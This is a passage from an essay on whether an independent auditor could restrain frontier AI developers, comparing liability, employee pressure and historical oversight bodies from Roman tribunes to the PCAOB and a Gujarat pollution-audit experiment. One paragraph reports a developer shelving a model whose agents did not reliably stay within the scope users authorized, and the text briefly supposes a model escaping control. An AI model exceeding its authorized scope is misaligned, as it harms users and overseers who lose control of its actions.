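Liability deters less when the possible damage exceeds what a company can pay. Suppose that a developer worth $100 billion takes a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected loss is $1 billion. It would take the risk for a gain of $2 billion, even though society would lose $8 billion on average. Liability therefore works best for harms that a company can afford and a victim can trace to it, and worst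 for the catastrophes that most worry supporters of an auditor. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap between the developer's expected loss and the expected damage.

A company's own directors and employees know more than any of these outsiders. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted him out lost their seats. The employees showed that they could overrule a board. That power is a check on management, but here they used it to restore the chief executive, and many of them owned equity that would have lost value if the company had collapsed.

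If voters are too weak to restrain developers, they are probably also too weak to make a legislature create an auditor that can, which is a problem for the whole argument. Supporters can answer that public attention comes in bursts. After a bad incident, voters may be strong enough to get one law passed, and a permanent body could keep using that law after voters have turned to other things. This is plausible, but it works only if the developers' power over politics is still limited when the law passes.

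The best evidence that existing checks work came in late September 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorized. No authority had ordered this. OpenAI gave up the release at its own expense while competing closely with other developers, after a summer in which its agents' behaviour had been front-page news.

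OpenAI's motive is unclear. Its engineers may have cared about the result, or its executives may have feared another scandal or a new law. If they feared a new law, the prospect of enforcement contributed to the decision. OpenAI also ran the tests, judged them and kept the right to change its mind. The case is good evidence that a developer will sometimes stop without an order when its own tests go badly and the public is watching. It is little evidence of what a developer would do about a fault the public can't see, or if it had less to lose from a scandal. The existing checks are stronger than supporters of an auditor often acknowledge, but they are weakest where a severe harm would fall on people outside the company's market.

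### Would the power to compel fill the gap?

An auditor that can stop a model may find out less than one that can only report. Engineers talk more freely to someone who is there to help than to someone who can cancel their launch. If the auditor has that power, the company's lawyers will also want to sit in on the interviews. A developer might even avoid running a worrying test, because the auditor could base an order on the result. On this view, giving the auditor more power would leave it with less evidence to act on, and an auditor that relied only on its good reputation might prevent more accidents.

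This is a serious objection, because developers know much about their frontier models that no one else does. A legislature can answer part of it by requiring certain tests and punishing concealment. It can also have one body investigate and another decide whether to issue an order. Engineers would still be somewhat less candid, because they would know that their answers might reach the second body.

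The power to compel is justified despite this drawback only where a report would change nothing. That was true of the hypothetical model that could help an amateur grow a virus, but not of the model that leaked customers' files. So the premise holds for a fairly small class of severe harms to outsiders, but is much weaker for the ordinary faults that auditors mostly find.

An auditor with only what Montesquieu called the power of rejecting could refuse a release that fails a standard, but it could not write the standard or tell the developer what to build. Montesquieu also thought that the Roman tribunes' right to halt executive work did endless harm, because such work often consists of quick operations. A legislature could reasonably demand much stronger evidence for switching off a model that hospitals already use, which interrupts their work, than for blocking a model before its release,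 which interrupts only a decision.

### Could an auditor hold its own?

The difference in resources is enormous. In 2023 the British government gave the forerunner of its AI Security Institute £100 million, a very large sum for such a body. Alphabet took in about that much every three hours in 2024. METR received about $17 million that year through the Audacious Project, which raises money for charities, and Alphabet took in that much in less than half an hour. Alphabet had about 183,000 employees at the end of 2024, although most of them did not work on AI. The British institute had more than a hundred technical staff in 2025, and METR had a few dozen people in all.

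A developer can use this advantage to hire the auditor's best people at several times their salary, answer a request for records with two million pages, or challenge every order in court. In the earlier example of a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, releasing a model a month early was worth $170 million on the cautious estimate. Such a company could spend as much as METR's entire grant on lawyers to save that month and still come out about $150 million ahead.

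But an auditor does not have to be as big as the company it audits. A restaurant inspector earns less than the owner of a restaurant chain and can still close a kitchen, because the police and the courts will back the inspector. The most important factor is probably which side loses from delay. If a developer is free to release its model until the auditor proves it dangerous, every month of argument helps the developer. If it must first show that its controls work, delay costs it money, so it has a reason to produce clear evidence quickly. A small auditor could cope under the second rule if it had enough experts to recognize bad evidence. However, a slow or timid auditor would hold up harmless models too.

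Madison also expected officials to defend their branch because their own ambitions depended on it. An auditor whose career depends on the developer's goodwill has an incentive not to challenge the developer, whatever the law allows. Public money, or a levy that developers can't withhold, would protect the auditor's income but wouldn't remove the hope of a better-paid job at the developer later.

### Why two large powers may share the gains

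The economist George Stigler attacked Galbraith's theory in 1954, arguing that two large powers facing each other need not check each other and may do better by sharing the gains. *Countervailing Power*, a dictionary article by Snyder (2008), cites Stigler as the theory's leading early critic.

For example, suppose consumers will buy 100 − P units of a product at price P, and each unit costs $20 to make. A single producer selling through many small shops makes the most profit at a price of $60, where it sells 40 units and earns $40 on each, for a total of $1,600. Now the shops merge into one chain that is strong enough to demand half the profit. If the two companies cut the price to $50, they would sell 50 units but make only $1,500 between them, so they keep the price at $60 and take $800 each. The chain has won half the producer's profit, but consumers still pay the same price.

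In *Countervailing Power*, a paper for the American Antitrust Institute, Alexander (2020) considers this outcome close to certain when one monopolist faces another. The two can reach it without an agreement, so they break no law. She cites research on American health insurance, in which larger insurers paid hospitals less but patients' premiums still went up.

Other economists have found conditions under which Galbraith was right. In a model by Mills (2013), a large retail chain plays two big suppliers off against each other, small shops also pay less, and consumer prices may fall. Chen (2003), in *Dominant Retailers and the Countervailing-Power Hypothesis*, also found that a powerful retailer can lower prices, but only if smaller rivals still compete with it. But Gaudin (2017), in *Vertical Bargaining and Retail Competition*, used a more general model and found that although concentrated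 retailers often win lower prices from their supplier, consumers usually end up worse off because the retailers also have more power over them.

An auditor can share in a developer's success through fees, access and future jobs, even though it does not buy or sell models and so has no monopoly profit to divide. Suppose an auditor with a contract worth $5 million a year finds a fault, and fixing it would cost the developer $170 million in delay. If the auditor describes the fault as minor, the developer saves the $170 million and the auditor keeps its contract. Nobody has to offer a bribe for this to happen, and the people who bear the risk have no say in it.

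Competition among auditors may make this problem worse, even though competition protected consumers in the retail models. If five auditors compete for a developer's business, the developer can hire the most lenient one. Competition helps the public only if someone other than the developer assigns the auditors or judges their work.

Alexander's exception for a government that acts for consumers supports using a public authority, whose officials can't legally keep a share of the profits. But those officials may come from the same group as the people they supervise, a problem Montesquieu noticed in Venice. The city had separate bodies to make laws, carry them out and judge cases, but all their members were nobles, so the three amounted to almost one power. Similarly, most people who understand frontier AI models well have worked at the few companies that make them. METR's founder, Beth Barnes,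 came from OpenAI, and that experience is part of what makes her organization useful. A rule that excluded everyone with such a background would keep the auditor independent but deprive it of the expertise it needs.

Stigler's objection allows that an auditor could succeed, but it shows that strength alone is not enough, because a strong auditor has more to sell. An auditor also needs some reason to use its power for the people at risk, and the balance-of-power theory does not provide one by itself.

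### The hardest premise

The fifth premise is that the auditor's power would be less dangerous than the developer's. This is the hardest premise to defend, because anything that helps an auditor resist developers also makes it more dangerous if it goes wrong. Secure funding protects it from developers, but also from a legislature that wants to rein it in. An auditor that can refuse a release can stop a reckless company, but it could equally stop a new rival that has done nothing wrong, just because an established developer dislikes it. Simon Whitney, an early critic of Galbraith whom Gaudin quotes, similarly argued in 1953 that a company big enough to force down its suppliers' prices may be big enough to exploit its own customers.

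A single auditor might also have more far-reaching power than any developer. Developers compete with one another, but a company refused by the only authorized auditor has no other auditor to turn to. Pettit's test therefore applies to the auditor as well as to developers. People who lose a useful service because of a mistaken order need a way to contest it, just as people at risk from a model do. Madison saw the same difficulty in designing a government, because the fallible people who run it need enough power to control others but must also be controlled themselves.

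The comparison is hard to base on evidence, because no developer has staged a coup and no auditor has yet had the power to stop a frontier model. Most of the available evidence comes from oversight bodies in other fields. The comparison also depends on what powers the auditor has. A body that can delay a release for 30 days, subject to appeal, is much less dangerous than one that can shut down any model indefinitely and in secret. Someone could consistently accept the first four premises and support only the weaker body.

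## Earlier bodies created to check a dominant company or class

Governments have long set up bodies to restrain companies or classes that have grown too strong for ordinary checks. Many of these bodies began with a charter, a legal grant that creates a body or permits it to operate. A charter states the body's powers and duties, and often an end date.

Legislators can use charters to check a powerful company in two ways. They can require the company to hold a charter, attach conditions and threaten to revoke it, or they can charter a second body to check the company. Both methods grant power as well as limiting it. In December 1783 Edmund Burke told the House of Commons that Magna Carta was a charter to restrain power, whereas the East India Company held "a charter to establish monopoly, and to create power". A charter for AI companies could restrain them through its conditions but also add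 to their power, because a scarce licence protects its holder from rivals that can't get one.

### Licensing the company itself

American national banks are the standard example of licensing. Since the 1860s, anyone opening one has needed a charter from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, part of the Treasury. The founders submit a business plan, show that they have enough capital and let the Office check their backgrounds. Examiners inspect the bank for as long as it operates, and some work full time inside the largest banks. The Office can order a bank to stop a practice, fine it, remove its managers or close it.

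Closing a bank is a believable threat because customers hardly notice. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation takes over the failed bank and usually sells it to another over a weekend, so depositors can reach their money on Monday. Nobody has built a similar arrangement for hospitals and companies that depend on a particular AI model.

Banks pay for their own supervision through fees, an arrangement that worked badly at the Office of Thrift Supervision, which supervised savings banks. A lender unhappy with its regulator could switch to the Office, as the mortgage company Countrywide did in 2007. A single savings bank, Washington Mutual, supplied more than a tenth of the agency's income. Washington Mutual failed in 2008, and Congress voted in 2010 to abolish the agency.

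Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, wants to apply the bank model to AI. The National AI Charter Act, which she proposed on 1 October 2026, would require every AI company to hold a federal charter to do business in the United States. According to her statement, *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026), the act would shut down companies that refuse a charter, break its terms or endanger the public. She added in The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026) that executives could face criminal penalties for reckless or repeated offences.

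Under the plan described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, while a new National AI Charter Authority, funded by charter fees, would approve smaller ones. Charters would need renewal every ten years. A company could own AI systems or the infrastructure they run on, but not both, and could not operate in search or social media. Its board would need a safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. High-risk systems would need federal approval before release, and federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown.

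Jayapal's proposal would use charters both to license AI companies and to create an authority to watch them. It is still a framework, not a bill, and it does not define "AI company". Google designs chips, runs a cloud service, owns a search engine and trains models, so it would apparently have to break itself up. Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* reports that Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, supports the proposal, and describes loss of a charter as a corporate death penalty.

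Approval by Congress is the riskiest part of the design. Investors already value many AI start-ups at more than $1 billion, so Congress would have to vote on individual companies, some far from the frontier. A company whose charter was about to expire would have a strong incentive to spend heavily on elections, and politicians would have leverage over it that had little to do with safety.

### The Roman tribunes

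By tradition, Rome's common people, the plebeians, left the city in 494 BC to protest their debts and abuse by the patricians, the hereditary nobility. They returned after the senate agreed to let them have tribunes. No account from the time survives, but the conflicting stories seem to have a core of fact, according to EBSCO's *Plebeian Tribunate*.

A Roman tribune could protect a citizen from a magistrate and veto the acts of magistrates, including the two consuls who headed the government. Tribunes had no police, so the plebeians swore to kill anyone who harmed one. The plebeian assembly elected tribunes for one-year terms, eventually ten at a time. The office was unpaid, so it went mostly to people with money.

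Patricians soon found a way round the veto. Livy, in *Ab urbe condita* (translated in 1912), attributes it to a senator named Appius Claudius, who saw that any tribune could also block a colleague's proposals. In Livy's account of a dispute in the late fifth century BC, senators used "persuasion, warning, and promises" to win over six tribunes, who agreed to veto a measure that two others were proposing. Livy wrote some 400 years later and may have embroidered the scene, but because each tribune could block the others, the senate could get its way by winning over only some of them.

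Historians disagree about how often Roman tribunes opposed the senate. Jochen Bleicken argued in 1955 that for much of the third and second centuries BC the tribunes served the senate's interests more than they opposed them. Lily Ross Taylor responded in *Forerunners of the Gracchi* (1962) with cases from the decades before 133 BC in which tribunes defied the senate, and twice jailed the consuls in disputes over the military draft.

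In 133 BC the tribune Tiberius Gracchus had the assembly remove a fellow tribune who was vetoing his land reform. A group of senators and their followers then beat Gracchus to death. For the next century, ambitious politicians worked through tribunes to pass laws and obtain military commands. The Roman writer Florus blamed the office for all the civil strife, claiming that tribunes gained domination for themselves while pretending to protect the plebeians. Russell (2015), in *The tribunate of the plebs as a magistracy of crisis*, suspects that Florus took this view from Livy. Florus and Livy both wrote under emperors. Their blame is one-sided, since senators started the killing in 133.

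The dictator Sulla stripped the tribunes of most of their powers in about 81 BC, and his successors had restored those powers by 70 BC. In 23 BC Augustus, the first emperor, took the tribunes' power for life without becoming a tribune. He gained their veto and personal protection but, unlike them, had no colleague who could block him and no one-year term. The historian Tacitus later wrote that Augustus chose this title to avoid calling himself king or dictator. The office of tribune survived for centuries but had almost no duties.

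### The Board of Control

By the early 1780s the East India Company, a London trading company with its own army, ruled Bengal. Its employees had come home rich while famine may have killed millions of Bengalis, and the company had needed a government loan. In 1783 Charles James Fox proposed handing its affairs to seven commissioners, who would also fill jobs in India. Opponents feared that control of so many jobs would keep Fox's party in power indefinitely. George III let the House of Lords know he would regard anyone who voted for the bill as an enemy, and they rejected it.

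William Pitt's India Act of 1784 created a Board of Control of six members, appointed by the king, with a right to see the East India Company's papers on the government of India. The Company's directors had to submit their orders on civil, military and tax matters to the Board before sending them. The Board could rewrite an order, and the directors then had to send the new version. If the directors failed to draft an order within 14 days of a request, the Board could write it for them. But Pitt left trade and most appointments to the directors, so the Board could steer the Company but could not use those jobs to reward its friends. From 1793 the Company paid the Board's salaries under an act of Parliament and could not withhold them.

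The Board soon established its authority over the directors. When they objected in 1788 to paying for four regiments, Pitt had Parliament confirm that the Board could make them pay. The Board had much less control over events in India, because a letter from London took about six months to arrive. The act of 1784 had called schemes of conquest "repugnant to the wish, the honour, and policy of this nation", yet Governor-General Richard Wellesley conquered large territories between 1798 and 1805. The Board could also start wars itself. John Hobhouse, its president when Britain invaded Afghanistan in 1838, later told a parliamentary committee that he, not the directors, had been responsible for the war.

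C. H. Philips, in *The East India Company, 1784–1834* (1940), traced how directors and their allies kept influence through seats in Parliament, where ministers needed their votes. Critics at the time thought double government let the Company and ministers blame each other. John Stuart Mill, who was not neutral because he had worked for the Company for 35 years, argued in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) that double government was better than rule by a minister who knew little about India.

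After the Indian rebellion of 1857, Parliament ended the East India Company's rule and abolished the Board of Control. The Board's last president became the first Secretary of State for India and took over the powers of both. Indians had no vote on these changes. The Board had checked the Company on behalf of the British government but did much less for the people the Company ruled.

### The Second Bank of the United States

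Congress chartered the Second Bank of the United States in 1816 for 20 years. Its main jobs were to look after the government's money and to restore a sound currency, because most state-chartered banks had stopped exchanging their paper notes for gold and silver during the War of 1812. Private shareholders owned four-fifths of the Bank and elected 20 of its 25 directors, and the U.S. president appointed the other five. The Bank funded itself from its profits.

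The Second Bank of the United States had no legal authority over state banks, but it could restrain them as a creditor. Suppose a state bank held $100,000 in silver and had issued $500,000 in notes. If merchants used $150,000 of those notes to pay import duties, the Second Bank would receive them as the government's banker. If it then demanded silver for all of them at once, the state bank could not pay. A state bank that expected such a demand would issue fewer notes.

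Under Nicholas Biddle, its president from 1823, the Bank used this power fairly steadily. Biddle told a Senate committee that the Bank could have destroyed almost any state bank but had injured none. Andrew Jackson used that boast against him in July 1832, when he vetoed the renewal of the Bank's charter and complained that "most of the State banks exist by its forbearance". Jackson attacked the Bank as a monopoly that enriched private and foreign shareholders, and warned against giving so much power to a few men who did not answer to the people.

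Biddle then did much to prove him right. After Jackson began moving federal deposits to state banks in 1833, Biddle cut lending sharply, partly to pressure Congress into renewing the charter by causing economic distress. The Bank had also lent money to newspaper editors and paid legal fees to Senator Daniel Webster, who defended it in Congress. The federal charter expired in 1836, and the Bank continued under a Pennsylvania charter until it failed in 1841.

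Arthur Schlesinger Jr., in *The Age of Jackson* (1945), presented Jackson's veto as part of a democratic revolt against business power. Bray Hammond, in *Banks and Politics in America* (1957), replied that Jackson's allies included bankers and speculators who wanted easier credit, and that he had destroyed a useful central bank. The loss of the Bank may not have caused the panic of 1837. Peter Temin, in *The Jacksonian Economy* (1969), traced the preceding inflation mainly to inflows of silver, which the Bank might not have been able to offset.

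### The Interstate Commerce Commission

American railroads in the 1880s often charged more for a short trip on a line without competitors than for a longer trip between cities served by several lines. They also gave secret discounts to large shippers. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required "reasonable and just" rates and banned the discounts. It also banned pools, in which railroads agreed to share traffic or revenue to keep rates up. The act created a five-member commission to apply these rules. The president appointed the members with the Senate's consent, no more than three could belong to one party, and Congress paid for their work.

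The Interstate Commerce Commission could order a railroad to stop overcharging, but it needed a court to enforce the order. Railroads sometimes withheld their best evidence until the case reached court, which made the Commission look careless. By 1905, railroads had won 15 of the 16 cases that reached the Supreme Court. In one of them, decided in 1897, the Court held that Congress had never given the Commission power to set future rates.

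In the Hepburn Act of 1906, Congress gave the Interstate Commerce Commission the power to set a maximum railroad rate after a complaint and a hearing. The rate took effect unless a court suspended it, and a railroad that disobeyed faced a penalty of $5,000 a day. From 1910 the Commission could also suspend a proposed increase while it investigated, and the railroad had to prove that the increase was reasonable. The railroads asked for large increases that year, and the Commission refused them in 1911.

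Historians dispute whether the railroads had wanted the Commission all along. Gabriel Kolko, in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965), argued that the railroads were the most important supporters of federal regulation, because their own pools kept collapsing and they hoped the government would hold rates steady. His evidence included advice that the railroad lawyer Richard Olney gave a railroad president in 1892. Olney advised against trying to abolish the Commission because it satisfied the public demand for supervision, while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal".

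But Olney was describing a commission that the courts had already weakened, so his description doesn't show that railroads had asked for it five years earlier. The act also banned pools, which many railroad managers wanted Congress to legalize. Edward Purcell, in *Ideas and Interests* (1967), found that businessmen of many kinds, including merchants hurt by the railroads' rates, had pressed for regulation. Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast (1989) studied votes in Congress and railroad share prices, and concluded that the act was a compromise from which both railroads and short-distance shippers gained. The argument that railroads controlled their own regulation is weakest for 1906, when they paid for a national publicity campaign against the commission's rate powers.

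Historians also disagree about what followed. Albro Martin, in *Enterprise Denied* (1971), blamed the Commission for refusing rate increases so often before the First World War that railroads could not afford to invest. Samuel Huntington's *The Marasmus of the ICC* (1952) argued that the Commission later came to depend on the railroads for political support. Both could be right, since they were writing mostly about different decades. Congress let the Commission set minimum rates as well as maximum ones in 1920, and added trucking to its remit in 1935. New trucking companies had to show that the public needed them, and existing carriers could object. The Commission had been created to protect customers from high prices, but it was now protecting companies from price competition. Congress removed most of these controls in 1980 and abolished the Commission at the end of 1995.

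### Enron, Arthur Andersen and the PCAOB

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for non-audit work. Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. The firm gave up auditing public companies within weeks. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Andersen's fall left four large auditors instead of five, and prosecutors became wary of destroying another. When they had evidence in 2005 that KPMG had sold illegal tax shelters, they accepted $456 million and a promise of reform.

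Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in July 2002 to check the auditors. The PCAOB, legally a nonprofit corporation, registers audit firms, sets auditing standards, inspects audits and disciplines firms. A firm that loses its registration can't audit public companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints the board's five members and approves its budget every year, an arrangement that opponents have challenged in court. Most of the board's money comes from a compulsory levy, so an audit firm can't cut the board's funding by taking its business elsewhere. The SEC (2026) set the 2026 levy at $280.3 million from public companies and $25.7 million from brokers and dealers.

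The board inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Inspectors examine a sample of audits, chosen mainly for risk, and check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion when it signed. A deficiency in the audit does not necessarily mean the company's accounts were wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) explains in its latest report on Deloitte.

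Research suggests that inspections improve audits. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors in foreign countries that allowed the board's inspections with auditors in countries that refused them. Auditors in countries that allowed inspections were more likely to report serious weaknesses in a client's controls and to warn that a client might fail, though these countries may have differed in other ways too. However, KPMG hired people from the board and obtained confidential lists of which of the firm's audits the board planned to inspect. In 2019 the SEC fined KPMG $50 million over this and other misconduct.

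The board's willingness to punish has depended heavily on who led it. It imposed 75% of all the fines in its 23-year history during Erica Williams's roughly three and a half years as chair, according to Cornerstone Research's *SEC Actions Against Accounting and Auditing Firms and PCAOB Enforcement Activity Fall*. Fines reached a record $35.7 million in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Audit enforcement actions fall sharply in 2025* (2026). Williams was forced out in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). Fines for 2025 totaled $17.6 million, and less than 2% of that, about $350,000, came after she left.

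By then the board had barely survived an attempt to abolish it. On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have moved the board's work into the SEC. Journal of Accountancy's *Elimination of PCAOB can’t remain in budget bill, Senate official rules* explains that the Senate's parliamentarian ruled this a policy change, not a budget matter, so it would need 60 votes. The provision was dropped from the bill.

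The SEC could weaken the board without any such vote. In January 2026 it replaced most of the members and chose Demetrios Logothetis as chairman. He had retired in 2019 after forty years at Ernst & Young, one of the firms the board inspects. The SEC (2026) announced the changes as the start of "sensible, efficient oversight". The board's budget fell 9.4% in 2026. The board has approved $350 million for 2027, subject to the SEC's agreement, which would be about 12% below its 2025 budget (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). In August the board planned to close its office for investors' concerns (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

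The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, defends the cuts. He considers the levy a tax on public companies and the SEC's supervision a check on the board's considerable authority over audit firms. Enforcement has continued, and the board set up five specialist enforcement units in November, according to *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement* (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026).

The latest inspection results are harder to interpret. The four largest firms (the Big Four) audit about 80% of the American stock market by value. Inspectors found deficiencies in 26% of the Big Four audits they examined in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. EY's rate fell from 37% to 28% to 5%, which the firm credits to a $1 billion investment in technology and talent (Ho and Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*).

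*Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) suggests that the PCAOB may have become more lenient. It calculates that chance alone would produce such a large fall in the Big Four's deficiency rate about once in 14,000 times. That makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it can't distinguish better audits from more lenient findings. The other evidence is circumstantial. A firm can secretly challenge a draft finding before the board and then ask the SEC to review it, and the board approved EY's report two months after Deloitte's and KPMG's. The article acknowledges that its explanation is speculative.

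Some figures weaken his argument. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025) reports that the Big Four's rate was already as low as 12% in 2020, so 8% is less of a departure than it looks. Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors found fault with 66% of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025, so they were still looking for faults. They could still have gone easier on the four most influential firms, but investors can't tell whether they did because challenges to draft findings are confidential.

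### Which powers and money went with effective restraint

| Body | Main power | Who appointed it | Who paid | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman tribunes | Veto | Plebeian voters | Nobody | Augustus took the power for himself |
| Board of Control | Rewriting the Company's orders | The king | The Company, from 1793 | Its president took over the government of India |
| Second Bank | Demanding silver and gold for notes | Mostly private shareholders | Its own profits | Charter expired after a veto |
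| Interstate Commerce Commission | Setting rates, from 1906 | The president, with the Senate | Congress | Came to shelter carriers, then abolished |
| PCAOB | Inspection, fines, removal from the register | The SEC | A levy on public companies and brokers | Still active, with a smaller budget |

The Interstate Commerce Commission provides the best evidence of how much a regulator's powers matter, because the same body regulated the same railroads before and after its powers changed in 1906. Before then, the Commission had to persuade a court before an order took effect, and the railroads could usually win by delaying. After 1906, its orders took effect unless a court stopped them, so the railroads no longer benefited from delay, and the Commission began to hold rates down. Politics had also changed by 1906, so the new power was not the only cause.

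Routine access to information also seems to matter. The Board of Control read the Company's orders before they left London, and the PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year, so neither has had to wait for a scandal to learn what was going on. The Board failed where its information was six months old.

Who could cut off these bodies' funding mattered more than who provided it. The East India Company paid the salaries of the Board that supervised it, which could have led to capture, but the Company couldn't stop paying and the Board still overruled it. Audit firms can't reduce the PCAOB's levy, but the SEC can and has. The Second Bank had the safest income of these bodies until its charter expired, and its independence from elected officials was one of Jackson's best arguments against it.

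The companies and classes these bodies supervised rarely brought them down on their own. Augustus, Jackson and the British Parliament each did more damage to the body in question than the party it was meant to check, and so far the SEC has done more to shrink the PCAOB than the audit firms have. An AI auditor designed only to resist developers could be unprepared for a hostile president, or for one who wants to use its powers himself.

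Five cases can't show how often such bodies fail. This section includes them partly because they are famous, and bodies that quietly prevent disasters seldom become famous. Even if the five had been picked at random and all had ended badly, a true failure rate as low as 55% would produce that result about one time in twenty (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05). No one can observe what railroad rates or company accounts would have looked like without a checking body. The five also don't include a private testing company that grew up largely without government, as Underwriters Laboratories did.

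The harms were also easier to reverse than some of those that worry people about frontier AI. A commission that let a railroad charge too much in 1907 could lower the rate in 1908 and order refunds. If a developer loses control of a dangerous model and copies of it spread, no later order will recover every copy.

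## What makes an auditor independent

An auditor is independent of a company to the extent that the company cannot make it regret an unwelcome finding. A company has several ways of doing that, so it helps to ask six separate questions:

1. Who appoints the auditor? A company that makes the choice can look for someone lenient.
2. Who pays? Payment includes free goods and services as well as fees.
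3. Who can dismiss the auditor? A client that declines to renew a yearly contract has dismissed its auditor without having to give a reason.
4. Who controls access to models, staff and records, including the date on which access starts?
5. Who controls publication?
6. Where do the auditor's staff work next?

An auditor can do well on some of these questions and badly on others. The auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 have a legal right to a developer's records, but the developer hires them, pays them and redacts their reports before publishing them. METR has a large charitable grant but no right to examine an unreleased model. The PCAOB doesn't depend on audit firms for its appointments or its budget, but KPMG could still hire away its staff.

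### The audit experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on how much these arrangements matter comes from factories in western India. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit in three different seasons and measure the plant's smoke and waste water. Auditors needed technical qualifications, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for filing a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while doing one honestly at a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

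Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants subject to these private audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They left 240 plants in the old system and moved 233, chosen at random, to a new one with four changes:

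- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on accuracy. The half whose readings were closest to the colleges' got 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

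Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took measurements at plants in the old system, which showed how inaccurate the ordinary audits were. Auditors had reported that 93% of those plants met the limit for particles in smoke, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings.

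Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit in the old system and about 5% in the new one. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants they could not choose, so it is unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest firms.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary from plant to plant). For one common measure of water pollution, a change of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, compared with a legal limit of 30 and an average of 191. Water pollution accounted for most of the fall, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average fall depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings,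 the estimate dropped to 0.11, though they had evidence that those readings were genuine. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300.

Because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment, re-measurement and a higher fee together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Pay for accuracy came a year later, and the pollution that auditors reported jumped when it started, which suggests that it had an effect of its own. This evidence is weaker, though, because the researchers did not give it to some auditors and withhold it from others. They also doubt that some of the parts would work alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, for instance, a reputation for leniency would still win auditors business, even if someone re-measured a fifth of the readings.

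In terms of the six questions, the reform changed who appointed, paid and could dismiss the auditor. It did not change access or publication, and plants still knew in advance when the auditor was coming.

The auditors in Gujarat had no power to punish plants, but the regulator did. In the year before the study, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. When its own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, it issued a closure warning or disconnected the plant more than 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% for readings under one and a half times the limit. Nearly all the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties if auditors reported honestly. More truthful audits might have changed very little if the regulator had been unable to act on them.

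### More inspections with little effect

At the same time, the researchers tested whether more frequent government inspections would reduce pollution. This second experiment covered 960 plants, according to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that helped run it. Retired staff of the regulator made extra visits to randomly chosen plants, which raised their inspections from about two a year to four. These plants were more than twice as likely to be cited for breaking pollution standards, but their pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from no change.

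Duflo and colleagues have explained this result in two ways. Their preliminary account, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), suggests that the inspections had little effect because any penalty was still several steps away. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) instead attributes the result to poor targeting. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimated that these visits reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits.

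The two explanations are partly compatible. In a 2014 version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues found that the costs of regulation fell mostly on extreme polluters. Inspectors making random visits usually found plants with ordinary violations, which the regulator was unlikely to punish severely, so those plants had little reason to change. This supports the view that inspections achieve little without a credible penalty. The experiment doesn't prove this, because it varied the number of inspections but not the penalties.

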